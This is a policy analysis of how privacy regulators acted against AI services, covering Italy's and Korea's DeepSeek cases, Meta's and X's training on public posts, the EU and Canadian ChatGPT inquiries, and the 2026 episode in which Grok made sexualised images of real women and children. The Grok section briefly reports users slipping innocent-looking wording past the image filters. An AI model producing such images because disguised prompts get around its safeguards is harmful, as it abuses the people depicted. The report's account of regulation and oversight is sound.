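Italy imposed another ban in January 2025, this time on DeepSeek, which denied being subject to European law. Its chatbot had just reached the top of the download charts. On 28 January the Garante sent questions to the two Chinese companies behind the chatbot and gave them 20 days to reply.

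The next day the app disappeared from Apple's and Google's Italian stores. Pasquale Stanzione, the Garante's president, told the news agency ANSA (2025) that he didn't know whether this "was down to us or not". According to the Garante's *Provvedimento del 30 gennaio 2025* (2025), DeepSeek replied that it had itself removed the app. It said that it had not entered the Italian market and had no plans to, and that the GDPR did not apply to it.

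The Garante called this reply completely inadequate in a press release, *Artificial Intelligence* (2025). On 30 January it banned DeepSeek from processing the data of people in Italy, with immediate effect and no end date. It reasoned that the GDPR applied because people in Italy could use the service. It found that the privacy policy was available only in English and did not give a legal basis for each use of data, that DeepSeek stored the data in China without the required safeguards, and that the company had no representative in the EU. Unlike the ChatGPT conditions, the order did not list steps that would restore the service.

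The ban itself seems to have achieved little. The app had already gone by then, possibly because of the Garante's questions, and the website stayed open. Longo explains why the site was not blocked in *Deepseek, here's how the Privacy Guarantor wants to block it (for real)*, an article for the newspaper Il Sole 24 Ore. Italian law lets authorities make internet providers block pirated football and illegal betting sites, but it did not give the Garante the same power over privacy violations. The Garante wrote to an association of providers to point out the offence, and the association said it was open to dialogue but did not block anything.

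Italians could still use DeepSeek's web chat almost a year later. The Italian competition authority, AGCM (2025), recorded in December 2025 that it had been accessible from Italy since November 2023. AGCM was investigating whether DeepSeek warned consumers clearly enough about hallucinations, which are false statements that a model presents as fact. DeepSeek cooperated with this inquiry, attending a hearing and offering permanent warnings in Italian, a full Italian translation of its terms of use, and technical work to reduce hallucinations. AGCM accepted these commitments and closed the case without finding an infringement (*The Italian Competition Authority secures transparent information on "hallucination" risks*, 2026).

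DeepSeek had told one Italian authority that it was not in the Italian market, then negotiated with another about how to serve Italian users. The Garante's ban was still in force in March 2026, according to the Cross-Border Data Forum essay, which describes DeepSeek as "effectively excluded from the Italian market". AGCM's findings don't support that description. DeepSeek also publishes models for anyone to download, and a ban on its own service doesn't apply to copies that other people run.

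South Korea got further by starting with questions, which its regulator, the Personal Information Protection Commission (PIPC), sent to DeepSeek on 31 January 2025. DeepSeek appointed a local agent on 10 February and agreed to a suspension five days later, according to Asia Business Daily's *Temporarily Suspended from 6 p.m. on the 15th* (2025). The company had acknowledged failing to take some Korean privacy rules into account.

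The suspension was limited to app downloads. The Associated Press' *South Korea pauses downloads of DeepSeek's AI apps due to privacy concerns* (2025) reported that Apple's and Google's Korean stores had stopped offering the app. DeepSeek's website remained accessible, according to The Edge Malaysia's *New downloads of DeepSeek suspended in South Korea, data protection agency says* (2025). The PIPC said this seemed to be the first time that DeepSeek had voluntarily suspended its service, according to The Korea Times (2025), although DeepSeek had removed its own app in Italy two weeks earlier.

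During the suspension, the PIPC examined how the app handled data and found that DeepSeek was sending the text of users' prompts, along with information about their devices and networks, to Volcano, a cloud platform owned by the Chinese company ByteDance, Asia Business Daily reported. DeepSeek said it used the platform to improve security. According to the PIPC, DeepSeek stopped sending the prompts on 10 April.

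DeepSeek made other changes before the inspection ended. On 17 March, after the PIPC raised the matter, it began letting users opt out of having their data used for training, according to *DeepSeek ordered to revise personal data policies, delete mishandled user information*. It also started checking users' ages. DeepSeek had claimed not to collect data from children under 14 but had no way of knowing how old its users were, as Radio Free Asia's *China's DeepSeek transferred South Korean user info overseas* (2025) explains.

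On 23 April the PIPC recommended that DeepSeek delete the prompts it had already sent to Volcano, appoint a domestic representative and improve its security. Under Korean law, a company can refuse such recommendations, but if it accepts them within ten days, they have the same force as a corrective order and the company must report on its progress.

Downloads of DeepSeek resumed on 28 April with a privacy policy in Korean and a right to refuse transfers of data abroad. DeepSeek had accepted only part of the recommendations, according to Asia Business Daily's *DeepSeek Resumes App Downloads in Korea After Two Months*. The PIPC planned two follow-up reviews. In November 2025 it presented the voluntary suspension and the corrections in the final round of a competition for good administration, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Personal Information Protection Commission issued investigation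 finding on DeepSeek* (2025). The presentation shows that the PIPC considered the case a success, but is not independent evidence that DeepSeek kept to the changes.

DeepSeek may have treated the two privacy regulators differently because of both their markets and their demands. The PIPC's chair, Ko Hak-soo, said in March 2025 that the company considered the Korean market important, Asia Business Daily (2025) reported. DeepSeek had told Italy that it had no interest in the Italian market. The PIPC mostly required new controls and documents before DeepSeek could return, while the Garante objected to storing the data in China, which would cost much more to change. DeepSeek's later cooperation with AGCM, also an Italian regulator, suggests that the regulator's approach mattered as well as the market, although AGCM mainly wanted warnings and translations, which cost little.

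The Korean case is the clearest example so far of a regulator changing how a service works. The service stopped sending prompts to another company before downloads resumed.

### Meta's training on public posts

In spring 2024 Meta told European users that from 26 June it would train its AI models on adults' public posts and comments on Facebook and Instagram. The privacy group noyb complained to eleven national authorities and asked them to act urgently. The Irish Data Protection Commission, Meta's lead authority, asked the company to wait, and on 14 June Meta agreed to pause the plan across the EU and EEA.

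The Irish commission never had to issue an order. But it could have sought one, and other authorities could have tried emergency measures of their own, so Meta risked disputes in several countries if it went ahead. noyb's complaints probably added to the pressure, but nobody outside the negotiations can say how much they contributed compared with the commission.

In September 2024, the Irish Data Protection Commission sent questions to the European Data Protection Board, which answered them in Opinion 28/2024 on 17 December. The opinion shaped what regulators could ask of Meta.

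The first question was whether a trained model contains personal data. Developers had argued that a model holds only numerical settings. The Board held that a model trained on personal data is not automatically anonymous. An authority can treat one as anonymous only if it finds an insignificant likelihood of anyone extracting personal data about the people in the training set or obtaining it through ordinary prompts. It must consider all the means that someone is reasonably likely to use.

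Legitimate interest can justify training, the Board held, if the company passes the usual three-step test:

1. The company must have a lawful and clearly stated interest, such as developing a chatbot.
2. The training must be necessary for that interest, with no less intrusive way of achieving it.
3. The interests and rights of the people affected must not outweigh the company's interest. What those people could reasonably expect matters here, including whether they made the data public and whether they knew that it was online.

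A company that would otherwise fail the third step can try to pass it by adding safeguards. The Board's examples include replacing names with pseudonyms, waiting between collecting data and training on it, giving people a right to object without stating reasons, and filtering the model's output.

The last question was how a developer's unlawful training of a model affects the model's later use. If the model contains personal data, the breach may affect whether that use is lawful, and a second company that deploys the model should make appropriate checks first. If the model is anonymous, the GDPR no longer applies to its operation, and the earlier breach does not affect its later use.

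Meta began training on 27 May 2025. According to the Irish commission, Meta's revised plan included notices, a longer objection period and filters, which are quite close to the Board's examples. Meta also removed some identifying details from the data and made its objection form easier to use. These changes are the best evidence in any of these cases for the commission's claim that companies listen more once regulators have agreed on a position. But the commission had been discussing safeguards with Meta before it asked for the Board's opinion, so some of them might have come from those talks.

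The opinion also helped Meta, because it weakened noyb's argument that the company had to ask for consent. Meta still trained on adults' public posts and left it to users to opt out, so the Cross-Border Data Forum essay seems to overstate the change when it says the final conditions "bore little resemblance" to the original proposal.

The pause delayed Meta's products less than the company had suggested it would. Meta said in June 2024 that it could not launch its assistant, Meta AI, in Europe without European data. The assistant did arrive late, but Meta launched a limited version there in March 2025, two months before it began training on Europeans' posts.

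Brazil dealt with the same plan much faster. On 2 July 2024 its data protection authority, the ANPD, ordered Meta to stop using Brazilians' data for AI training, with a fine of 50,000 reais (about $9,000) for each day it failed to comply. The fine was trivial for Meta, but Brazil was a large market, with about 102 million active users on Facebook alone. Meta switched off some of its generative AI features there while it negotiated.

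The ANPD lifted the ban on 30 August, after Meta agreed to a compliance plan. Meta would notify users by email and in its apps, simplify the objection form and open it to non-users, and exclude the accounts of people under 18 from training while the ANPD continued its investigation. Like the Irish commission, the ANPD let Meta train on adults' public posts unless they objected.

Meta also paused in Britain in June 2024, at the request of the Information Commissioner's Office, and announced in September that it would go ahead, with a simpler form for users to object. The office said it had not given regulatory approval.

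Meta made broadly similar concessions after about two months in Brazil, three in Britain and eleven in the EU. The longer European pause produced a common legal position and somewhat fuller safeguards, but it's hard to believe the safeguards needed an extra eight months, and most of that time was probably delay. The comparison is imperfect because Meta was negotiating in all three places at once and may have offered Brazil and Britain measures it had first prepared for Ireland.

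### X and the training of Grok

The Irish commission had less success persuading X, formerly Twitter. On 7 May 2024, X began using its European users' public posts by default to train Grok, the chatbot made by its sister company xAI. It did not start offering users a way to opt out until July. Unlike in Meta's case, the data was already in use when the regulator tried to stop it.

In August the Irish commission asked the High Court in Dublin to order X to suspend, restrict or stop the processing. It used an urgent power in Ireland's 2018 data protection law, the first time any lead authority had taken such a step over AI. X called the request unwarranted and overbroad.

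On 8 August X agreed to suspend its use of the posts it had collected from people in the EU and EEA between 7 May and 1 August 2024. On 4 September it agreed to keep to those terms permanently, and the Irish commission dropped the case before the court ruled. X had refused to stop when the commission first asked, so the court application is the most likely reason it changed its position.

X's undertaking covered only European posts from that period of about three months, although the Cross-Border Data Forum essay says that X agreed to "permanently suspend the processing". It did not forbid X from training on later posts. In April 2025 the Irish commission opened an inquiry into the use of Europeans' public posts to train Grok, which suggests that the practice had not ended.

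The case also did not visibly delay the product. xAI released Grok-2 on 13 August 2024, five days after X gave its undertaking. The case probably kept a particular set of data out of further training, if X did what it promised. There was no public inspection of xAI's training data, and the undertaking did not require xAI to withdraw any model that had already been trained on the posts.

### Telling a changed practice from a delay

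A company's original, dated plan would be the most basic evidence of what regulators changed. OpenAI's case is fairly easy to assess because ChatGPT was already on the market, and anyone could compare the service before and after the ban. Meta had not started its plan, so there was no earlier practice to compare. If regulators published a company's first risk assessment alongside the final one, readers could see which safeguards the company added after the talks.

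An auditor would need the company's internal records of the data used in a particular training run to check that it left out the posts of people who had objected. Even an easy-to-use objection form barely changes the training data if only one user in a thousand fills it in.

Outsiders can check some changes. A researcher can record the traffic from DeepSeek's phone app to see whether it still sends prompts to Volcano, or pose as a 12-year-old and try to open a ChatGPT account. These tests are most informative a year or more after a ban, when the company is no longer under pressure to satisfy the regulator. Replika's age check shows why testing is useful. The regulator could have counted it as compliance because it existed, but it did not work properly.

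Comparisons with places where no regulator intervened also help. If the company made the same change there at the same time, it may have already planned the change or decided to use one version everywhere. Internal plans from before the intervention would help distinguish these explanations. Kreitmeir and Raschky used other countries as a comparison to measure the ban's harms, but nobody seems to have studied as carefully whether the bans improved privacy.

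Meta's case may offer the best chance to test whether a pause makes a difference. When the Irish commission allowed the training to proceed in May 2025, it required Meta to report that October on how well its safeguards were working. If that report shows how many people objected, how much data Meta removed, and how often its models still reveal personal details, it would be much better evidence of the eleven-month pause's effect than anything now public.

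## Two coordinated inquiries into ChatGPT

Italy banned ChatGPT on its own, within days of a data leak. Two groups of regulators soon began slower, coordinated inquiries into the same product. The EU's national authorities formed a taskforce in April 2023, and four Canadian privacy offices opened a joint investigation in May. The Europeans agreed on common questions but kept separate case files, while the Canadians pooled their evidence and published one set of findings. Three years later, only the Canadian findings still stood, and they concerned two models that OpenAI had already retired.

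### How the European taskforce worked

The European Data Protection Board created the taskforce to coordinate the national cases against OpenAI, which did not yet have a lead authority, according to BABL AI's *EDPB Taskforce Report Highlights GDPR Compliance Issues for ChatGPT*. *AI, ChatGPT and the EDPB*, a briefing by the law firm William Fry, says every EU authority belonged to the taskforce.

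The taskforce's members told one another about their dealings with OpenAI, coordinated their public statements and looked for questions that needed a common answer. They also wrote a questionnaire that several of them sent to the company. But each authority handled its own case under its national procedure and could reach its own conclusion. The taskforce could not make a finding against OpenAI or order it to do anything.

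The European Data Protection Board's ChatGPT taskforce published a report on 23 May 2024, thirteen months after the taskforce began. The report divides OpenAI's use of data into stages: collecting training data (largely by scraping), filtering it, training on it, handling users' prompts and ChatGPT's answers, and training on those prompts. A company may have a good legal case for using data at one stage but not at another.

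OpenAI relied on legitimate interest to justify scraping. The taskforce did not decide whether that was enough, but it described safeguards that could help a company pass the test, such as setting precise criteria for what to collect, leaving out sources like public social media profiles, and deleting or anonymising personal data before training. It was stricter about sensitive data, such as a person's health or political opinions, and said that finding such information on a public web page does not show that the person meant to make it public.

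The taskforce was fairly lenient about notifying people whose data OpenAI had scraped, because contacting everyone named in data from across the web is impractical and a GDPR exemption might apply. Users are easy to reach, however, so OpenAI had to tell them that it might train on what they typed. It also could not use its terms of service to make users responsible for personal data in their prompts.

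The taskforce's view on accuracy could matter most. It accepted that OpenAI trains ChatGPT to produce text that is likely but not always true, but pointed out that people tend to believe its answers about others. It therefore said OpenAI should explain how unreliable the answers are. The taskforce added that such warnings are useful but do not satisfy the GDPR's accuracy principle, and it did not specify what would. On a strict reading, any chatbot that sometimes invents facts about people could breach the law, even with a disclaimer.

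All of these were "preliminary views". According to the news site DailyAI, the taskforce wrote that it could not yet fully describe the results of the national investigations, which were still running. DailyAI concluded that it was still unclear whether companies like OpenAI were complying. The taskforce's report did not prejudge any authority's decision, according to PONT Data&Privacy's *EDPB report on the work of the ChatGPT Taskforce* (2024). Firmer conclusions would also have let OpenAI argue that regulators had made up their minds before hearing its defence.

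### What became of the national inquiries

Several authorities opened inquiries in spring 2023, including France's, which received at least five complaints. Poland's authority took up a complaint from Lukasz Olejnik, a security researcher, about false biographical details that ChatGPT had produced. In April 2024 noyb filed a complaint in Austria, also about accuracy. Soon after Italy announced its €15 million fine that December, an official from another EU authority told the Cross-Border Data Forum essay's writer that that authority's own OpenAI decision was ready and would appear imminently.

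It had still not appeared in March 2026. Italy's was then the only final European decision about the period of ChatGPT's launch, and the Rome court's ruling that month left no such decision in force.

Part of the explanation is that the Irish commission became OpenAI's lead authority halfway through. The taskforce said in its report that national authorities should hand over pending cases about continuing breaches but could finish cases about breaches that had already ended. That distinction is hard to apply to a language model. If a company trained a model unlawfully in 2022 and people still use it in 2024, lawyers can argue either way about whether the breach has ended. The Cross-Border Data Forum essay suggests that the change of lead authority may have absorbed or frozen several national cases, but it also raises the possibility that authorities had become more cautious as the political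 mood turned against regulation.

Before then, the Board could not use its power to bind its members, because there was no lead authority whose draft decision it could rule on. The national authorities were most active against OpenAI when their network had only its informal tools.

The essay nevertheless credits the investigations and the taskforce with adding to the pressure that led OpenAI to open a European office, appoint a data protection officer and publish a privacy policy for Europe. That is plausible for the appointment and the policy. The office is weaker evidence of their influence. Opening it gave OpenAI one lead regulator instead of more than two dozen, which was a good reason to do so with or without a taskforce.

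### How the Canadian offices investigated

The Canadian case began in April 2023 with one person's complaint that OpenAI had used their information without consent. In May the federal office closed that complaint and opened a broader investigation on its own initiative, together with the offices of Quebec, British Columbia and Alberta. The four offices limited the investigation to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the models that ran ChatGPT at the time.

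They had three main sources of evidence, according to the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada:

- OpenAI gave long written answers through its lawyers, including the results of its own internal tests.
- Investigators interviewed several OpenAI employees at its headquarters in San Francisco, by video, and at the federal office near Ottawa.
- Between November 2023 and May 2024 staff tested ChatGPT in the federal office's laboratory. They opened accounts, noted when warnings appeared, exported their data and asked about people to see whom ChatGPT treated as a public figure.

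The offices also asked to examine OpenAI's systems, but the company refused, citing security, confidentiality and operational reasons. The federal office has the power to compel evidence but apparently did not use it to get access. The offices could therefore check what any user could see, but mostly had to rely on OpenAI's account of what happened during training. For instance, OpenAI told them, without corroborating evidence, that in an internal test GPT-3.5 had blocked 98% of private or sensitive information from its answers and GPT-4 had blocked all of it.

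### What the Canadians found

The offices accepted that building a chatbot was a legitimate purpose, but found that OpenAI had collected far too much personal information for it. OpenAI had removed some categories of site from its web data, such as those with pirated or adult content, but had left in social media, discussion forums and websites aimed at children.

OpenAI answered that it had no less intrusive way to build a capable model. The offices rejected this because OpenAI had since developed a filter that masks personal details before training. They reasoned that with enough innovation, OpenAI could have trained the earlier models that way at a comparable cost. This inference is debatable because a filter that works in 2025 does not prove that OpenAI could have built one several years earlier, and the offices conceded that it may have faced technical hurdles.

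The federal, British Columbia and Alberta offices also found that OpenAI had no valid consent for the scraping. OpenAI had argued that people who post openly on the web implicitly agree to such uses. The offices replied that nobody could have expected their old posts to train a technology they had never heard of, and that much of the information about people came from posts by others.

On accuracy, the offices cited OpenAI's own figures as evidence against it. In the company's tests across nine subjects, GPT-4 gave correct answers about 70 to 80% of the time, and GPT-3.5 scored 19 percentage points lower on average. OpenAI objected that these tests did not measure statements about people, but when the offices asked for a test that did, the company had none for either model. In the laboratory, ChatGPT wrongly linked an academic to a research project and repeated the claim when the tester asked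 it to confirm.

People also had trouble exercising their rights over their data. The export tool gave users files that most of them could not read. OpenAI would search its training data for a person only if it could match the data to them by an identifier such as an email address or telephone number. It could not remove a person's information from a trained model, so it blocked that information from ChatGPT's answers.

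The offices concluded that OpenAI had launched ChatGPT without first measuring how accurate it was about people or deciding how long to keep their data. A co-founder had told the press that factuality was the company's biggest concern before the launch, and that OpenAI released ChatGPT after "limited evaluations" suggested it was somewhat more factual than other models. The offices treated this as evidence that OpenAI knew about the risk and released it anyway.

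### One investigation, different conclusions

All four offices found the complaint well founded and agreed on most of the facts, but they disagreed about whether OpenAI had fixed the problem. The table draws on the full findings and the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Summary of joint investigation into OpenAI's ChatGPT*.

| Office | Had OpenAI resolved it? | Main reason |
| --- | --- | --- |
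| Federal | Conditionally, on every issue | New safeguards reduce the risk, and people now know more about AI training |
| Quebec | Conditionally on purposes, individual rights and accountability, but not on consent or retention. No finding on openness or accuracy | OpenAI did not check consent for scraped data, and trained on users' chats by default |
| British Columbia | No | Provincial law does not allow OpenAI to infer consent for scraped data |
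| Alberta | No | The same, under its own similar law |

The federal office said OpenAI could now rely on implied consent. It reasoned that the filter had reduced the privacy risk and that the public had become familiar with chatbots, so people were more likely to expect companies to train on what they post. Oddly, this reasoning means that ChatGPT's own popularity helped make OpenAI's practice lawful, and a company that had waited for consent before launching would have gained nothing from it.

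British Columbia and Alberta could not follow this reasoning because their laws are more specific. A company there can assume consent if a person voluntarily gives it information for an obvious purpose, or if it notifies the person and offers a reasonable chance to refuse. Someone who wrote a forum post in 2009 did not give it to OpenAI and received no notice. The two provincial offices concluded that OpenAI "cannot obtain" consent for this data under their laws, according to the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Overview of the Joint Investigation of OpenAI OpCo, LLC* (2026).

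That would seem to make a large part of ChatGPT's training unlawful in two provinces. Both offices can issue orders, but neither ordered OpenAI to do anything. They declined to rule on newer models and joined the other offices in monitoring whether the company keeps its promises. Perhaps they thought no order would work, since OpenAI can't easily separate British Columbians' posts from everyone else's, and blocking ChatGPT in the province would mainly hurt users there.

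Quebec's commission made the most specific recommendation. Since 22 September 2023, Quebec law has required technology products with privacy settings to default to the most private one. ChatGPT's setting for training on users' chats was on by default. OpenAI argued that the rule covers only disclosing information to outsiders, and that users made a choice when they clicked "continue" during sign-up. The commission rejected both arguments and recommended that OpenAI turn the setting off by default.

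*ChatGPT Trains on Your Chats by Default* (2026), a post on The AI Downside, a blog critical of AI, reports that ChatGPT's consumer version still trained on chats by default in September 2026. If this is also true in Quebec, OpenAI has not followed the recommendation. The commission can order the change and impose fines, so the setting would be a good test of whether companies are more likely to follow a recommendation from a regulator with such powers.

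### What OpenAI changed and what it promised

OpenAI disputed most of the findings, but it described several new safeguards in its response to the preliminary report, a confidential draft that the offices had sent it for comment.

The most important measure was the filter, which masks names, phone numbers and other identifying details in scraped and licensed data before training, and in the users' chats that OpenAI trains on. It uses context to distinguish private people from public figures and fictional characters. After OpenAI adapted the filter to a small part of a public benchmark, it caught 98 to 99% of the personal information there and wrongly flagged 3 to 6% of other text. These are good results, but they come from OpenAI's own tests, and the offices could not test the filter on real training data. The training sets contain trillions of words, so even a 1% miss rate would leave in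 a great deal of personal information.

OpenAI also adopted a formal retention policy. Previously it had kept raw scraped data for as long as it needed the data to train new models, with no fixed limit. It now withdraws old datasets from model development once it no longer needs them, but it moves them to a locked archive that only a small group of employees can open instead of deleting them. The federal office accepted this for data that OpenAI collects lawfully in future, while Quebec's commission wanted OpenAI to explain the archive to users or else destroy or anonymise the data.

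Third, OpenAI can now stop ChatGPT from giving a single false or private detail about a public figure without blocking everything else about them. It can also make ChatGPT search the web before answering questions about someone who has asked for a correction.

On accuracy, OpenAI pointed to its published evaluations. In one test of questions about people, the models averaged 41% correct without web access. In another, GPT-5 wrote short biographies in its slower reasoning mode, and about 1% of its claims were false with web search and 3.7% without it. But the biographies were of notable people, so the results are weak evidence of how often ChatGPT invents things about private people.

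OpenAI and the offices then negotiated over what remained. The offices acknowledged that the final commitments "vary in many respects" from what they had recommended, and the differences are large:

| What the offices recommended | What OpenAI did or agreed to do |
| --- | --- |
| Stop collecting from sources full of personal information, such as social media and forums | Keep using public posts, but mask identifying details |
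| Train future models only on personal data with valid consent | Continue to rely on implied consent |
| Show a permanent, prominent warning against sharing sensitive information | Show a notice before the first prompt to people using ChatGPT without an account, and publish a blog post |
| Display how accurate ChatGPT is about people | Publish test results on a separate page, and link to an article about accuracy from the blog post |
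| Give a source for every personal fact, or mark those without one | Give sources when ChatGPT searches the web |

OpenAI kept the practices that mattered most to it, scraping the web and training on chats unless users object, but agreed to make both less intrusive and to explain them better. The settlement also lets OpenAI go on paying people to read users' chats, a practice described in *Hundreds of contractors are reportedly reading real ChatGPT conversations* (Constantin, 2026). The Canadian offices had found that many early users did not know people might read their chats, and the settlement requires OpenAI to mention this in its notices.

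The commitments had deadlines, counted from 6 May 2026:

- **On publication:** a blog post for Canadians about OpenAI's privacy practices. OpenAI's spokesperson said that it had published the post, according to Narcity's *OpenAI failed to respect privacy laws, probe finds*.
- **By 6 August 2026:** the notice for people without an account, and a clearer article about where training data comes from.
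- **By 6 November 2026:** data exports that ordinary people can read, with an explanation of how to challenge them; a report confirming that OpenAI does not use archived datasets to develop models; and a test of a safeguard that makes ChatGPT refuse to give the names or birth dates of public figures' children and other young relatives.

OpenAI must also send the offices quarterly reports, with evidence, until it has met all the commitments. Neither side appears to have announced whether OpenAI met the August and November deadlines. Anyone in Canada can check the commitments due in August by opening ChatGPT without logging in and reading the article. The archive commitment is harder to check, because only the offices will see OpenAI's report on it, and they have never had access to the systems the report describes.

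### Japan and South Korea acted alone

Two Asian regulators dealt with OpenAI in 2023 without joining a coordinated inquiry, and both finished their first actions within months. In June, Japan's privacy regulator warned the company not to collect sensitive personal data, such as medical histories, without consent. It told OpenAI to remove such data as soon as possible after collection, to delete or anonymise any that remained before building a training set, and to explain in Japanese how it used data. It did not impose a fine.

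In July, South Korea's regulator fined OpenAI 3.6 million won, about $2,800, for failing to report the March data leak in time. The leak had affected 687 users in the country. The regulator also recommended that OpenAI improve its privacy practices.

Neither action was backed by nearly as much evidence as the Canadian findings, and the fine was too small to matter to OpenAI. But almost three years before the Canadians published their findings, Japan had asked OpenAI to remove sensitive data before training. One regulator working alone could identify the problem quickly. The Canadians spent the extra time mainly on proving it, hearing OpenAI's objections and negotiating a remedy.

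### Which changes did the Canadian investigation cause?

The federal Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada published the findings with a news release, *Joint investigation by Canadian privacy regulators into OpenAI’s ChatGPT* (2026). The office claimed in the headline that the investigation "leads to better protections", but wrote more cautiously in the text that OpenAI had acted "in the wake of" the investigation, which is easier to defend.

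The date of the preliminary report would help to settle the matter, but the offices left it out of their findings. They sent the report after they finished gathering evidence, so no earlier than May 2024, when their laboratory tests ended. OpenAI's response included results for GPT-5, which the company released in August 2025, so at least part of the response came after that release.

OpenAI offered a form for opting out of training in February 2023, before Italy's ban and before any Canadian complaint. It added a setting in April 2023, during the ban, but people who used it lost their chat history. The Canadian offices called this a "deceptive design pattern" because opting out of training didn't require losing chat history. By October 2023 only a negligible number of Canadian users had opted out. In April 2024, while the Canadian offices were still testing ChatGPT, OpenAI let users opt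 out and keep their history. The offices' questions may have contributed to this change, but so may complaints from users or pressure from Europe.

Web search is the least convincing example of the regulators' influence. It makes ChatGPT's answers easier to check, and the federal office counted it as an accuracy measure, but OpenAI had a commercial reason to build it, since it wanted to compete with Google. Customers also want fewer false answers, so OpenAI would have worked on hallucinations without any regulator.

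The filter is harder to judge. OpenAI said it introduced the filter during the investigation and used it throughout the training of its current models. It had less to gain commercially from masking the names of private people, which uses computing power and may remove useful text, though it lowers the risk of lawsuits and embarrassing leaks. Regulatory pressure therefore probably mattered. But Japan had asked for something similar in 2023, and the European taskforce and the European Data Protection Board had recommended such measures in 2024. OpenAI had reason to satisfy all of them with one tool, and no public evidence shows that Canada's request was decisive.

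The evidence that Canadian regulators influenced OpenAI is strongest for the smaller commitments from the final negotiations. Quebec's commission objected that people using ChatGPT without an account saw the notice about training only after sending their first message. On 24 March 2026, OpenAI told the commission that it would show the notice before the first message. It is hard to think of another reason for that change at that time. The more readable data exports and the safeguard for public figures' young relatives also closely match the offices' requests. These are real improvements, but they don't change what OpenAI can collect or train on.

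OpenAI retired GPT-3.5 in July 2024 and GPT-4 in April 2025, long before the offices published their findings. Newer models had replaced both, so OpenAI would have retired them even without the inquiry. The federal office still counted their retirement as one reason for treating the complaint as conditionally resolved, because OpenAI had stopped using models that it had trained without the new safeguards.

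GPT-4 powered ChatGPT for about two years, and the investigation took three. An investigation that slow can influence later models but can't protect people from the one it examines. The Canadian offices assessed the later models from OpenAI's descriptions, without testing them. The federal office could rerun its laboratory tests on the current ChatGPT, and the results would be better evidence of what the investigation achieved than OpenAI's quarterly reports.

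## Joint statements and the 2026 action against Grok

The Canadian investigation of ChatGPT took three years. A joint statement takes much less work, and dozens of regulators can sign one within weeks, because they don't have to prove that a company broke the law or agree on a penalty. Regulators hope that a company will take a demand from many countries more seriously than a demand from one. They issued joint statements against data scraping in 2023 and 2024, and another in February 2026 after people used the chatbot Grok to make sexualised images of real women and children.

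### The data-scraping statements

The twelve regulators that signed the first statement, on 24 August 2023, included those of Australia, Britain, Canada, Hong Kong, Mexico and Switzerland. None came from the United States or an EU country. The signatories sent the statement to the owners of Facebook, YouTube, TikTok, LinkedIn, Weibo and X, and asked for a reply within a month. They wanted each company to put a team in charge of preventing scraping, limit how many profiles one account could visit in an hour or a day, detect bots, and take legal action against scrapers.

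The companies that answered said they already used many of these measures and described others, such as varying the design and web addresses of their pages to confuse automated tools. Regulators from Spain, Israel, Guernsey and Monaco joined the concluding statement of October 2024. The regulators did not publish which company had adopted which measure or when, so outsiders can't tell whether the first statement changed anything.

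Platforms also had a commercial reason to stop scraping, because AI developers were taking posts that the platforms could sell or use to train their own models. On 1 July 2023, seven weeks before the first statement, X limited how many posts people could read, and its owner, Elon Musk, blamed scraping.

In 2024, regulators added the expectation that platforms obey privacy law when they train language models on their own users' posts. The same motive gave platforms a reason not to comply, because a company that guards its posts from rivals may still want to train on them. The strongest action on this subject came before the 2024 statement, when Ireland's regulator took X to court over its training of Grok.

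### How Grok became a tool for undressing people

X's sister company xAI offers Grok in three forms:

- **The @Grok account** replies publicly to users who mention it in a conversation on X, so everyone who can see the conversation can see the images.
- **Grok on X** is a private chatbot inside the social network.
- **Standalone Grok** is a separate app and website.

The @Grok account gained the ability to edit images in about April 2025. In July, xAI gave all three versions a new image model, Grok Imagine, which was better at preserving a person's face when editing. On 23 and 24 December, the company added an "Edit Image" button to pictures across X, including those posted by other people. The button made the editing feature much easier to find.

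Within days, users were asking Grok to undress people in ordinary photographs. X and xAI said they began investigating on 28 December, according to the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Commissioner-initiated complaints concerning X Corp.’s and X.AI LLC’s compliance with PIPEDA* (2026). They blamed "adversarial users" who had found innocent-looking words that got past the filters.

The Canadian findings give the dates of the companies' own measures. *Tracking Regulator Responses to the Grok 'Undressing' Controversy* (Hendrix and Jahangir, 2026) is the best record of the first official reactions.

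| Date | Event | Who acted |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 23–24 December 2025 | The "Edit Image" button appears on X | xAI |
| 2 January 2026 | Paris prosecutors confirm that they will investigate | Criminal prosecutors |
| 3 January | India demands a report on what X has done | Government ministry |
| 5 January | Ofcom demands an explanation from X, due on 9 January | Britain's communications and online-safety regulator |
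| 8 January | The European Commission orders X to keep all documents about Grok until the end of 2026 | EU regulator of large online platforms |
| 8 January | @Grok stops making sexualised images of identifiable people, and only paying subscribers can make any images with it | xAI and X |
| 10 January | Indonesia blocks Grok | Communications ministry |
| 11 January | Malaysia restricts access to Grok | Communications regulator |
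| 12 January | Ofcom opens a formal investigation of X | Online-safety regulator |
| 14 January | The block on sexualised images extends to Grok on X and standalone Grok | xAI |
| 15 January | Canada opens an investigation of the Grok images | Privacy regulator |
| Mid-January | The Philippines blocks Grok | Government agencies |
| By 23 January | Malaysia and the Philippines restore access | Communications regulator and government agencies |
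| 26 January | The European Commission opens a formal investigation | EU platform regulator |
| 1 February | Indonesia restores access on conditions | Communications ministry |
| 3 February | Britain's Information Commissioner's Office opens a formal investigation | Privacy regulator |
| 17 February | Ireland's Data Protection Commission announces an inquiry | Privacy regulator |
| 23 February | 61 authorities publish a joint statement | Privacy regulators |

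### How many images, and how far they fell

The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group that monitors online abuse, produced the best-known estimate of how many sexualised images Grok posted on X. It used an AI system to identify such images in a random sample of 20,000 from the 4.6 million images that Grok posted there between 29 December and 8 January. From that sample, it estimated that Grok had posted about 3 million sexualised images, including more than 23,000 of children.

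The total is probably a good estimate of what the group counted, which included realistic images of people in underwear or swimwear. But the group did not look at the original photographs or the users' requests, so it could not say how many people had consented or were already wearing similar clothes. News reports gave a lower figure, 1.8 million, for a similar period. The estimate for children is based on only about a hundred images in the sample, so chance alone could move it by around a fifth in either direction.

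*Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) describes the 23,000 images as child sexual abuse material, which goes further than the estimate. Legal definitions vary by country, and many sexualised images of children may not meet them. Hendrix and Jahangir reported that Australia's online-safety regulator had reviewed some reports of possible child exploitation by early January and found none that met its legal threshold. The Privacy Commissioner of Canada nevertheless concluded that child sexual abuse material was present on X and xAI's platforms, partly because the companies had not denied it to him.

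AI Forensics, a European non-profit that investigates algorithms, sampled Grok's images before and after the first restrictions. Over half of the more than 20,000 images it examined from 25 December to 1 January contained people in minimal clothing, and about 2% showed people who appeared to be 18 or younger. By 13 and 14 January, the share with people in minimal clothing had fallen to nearly 10%.

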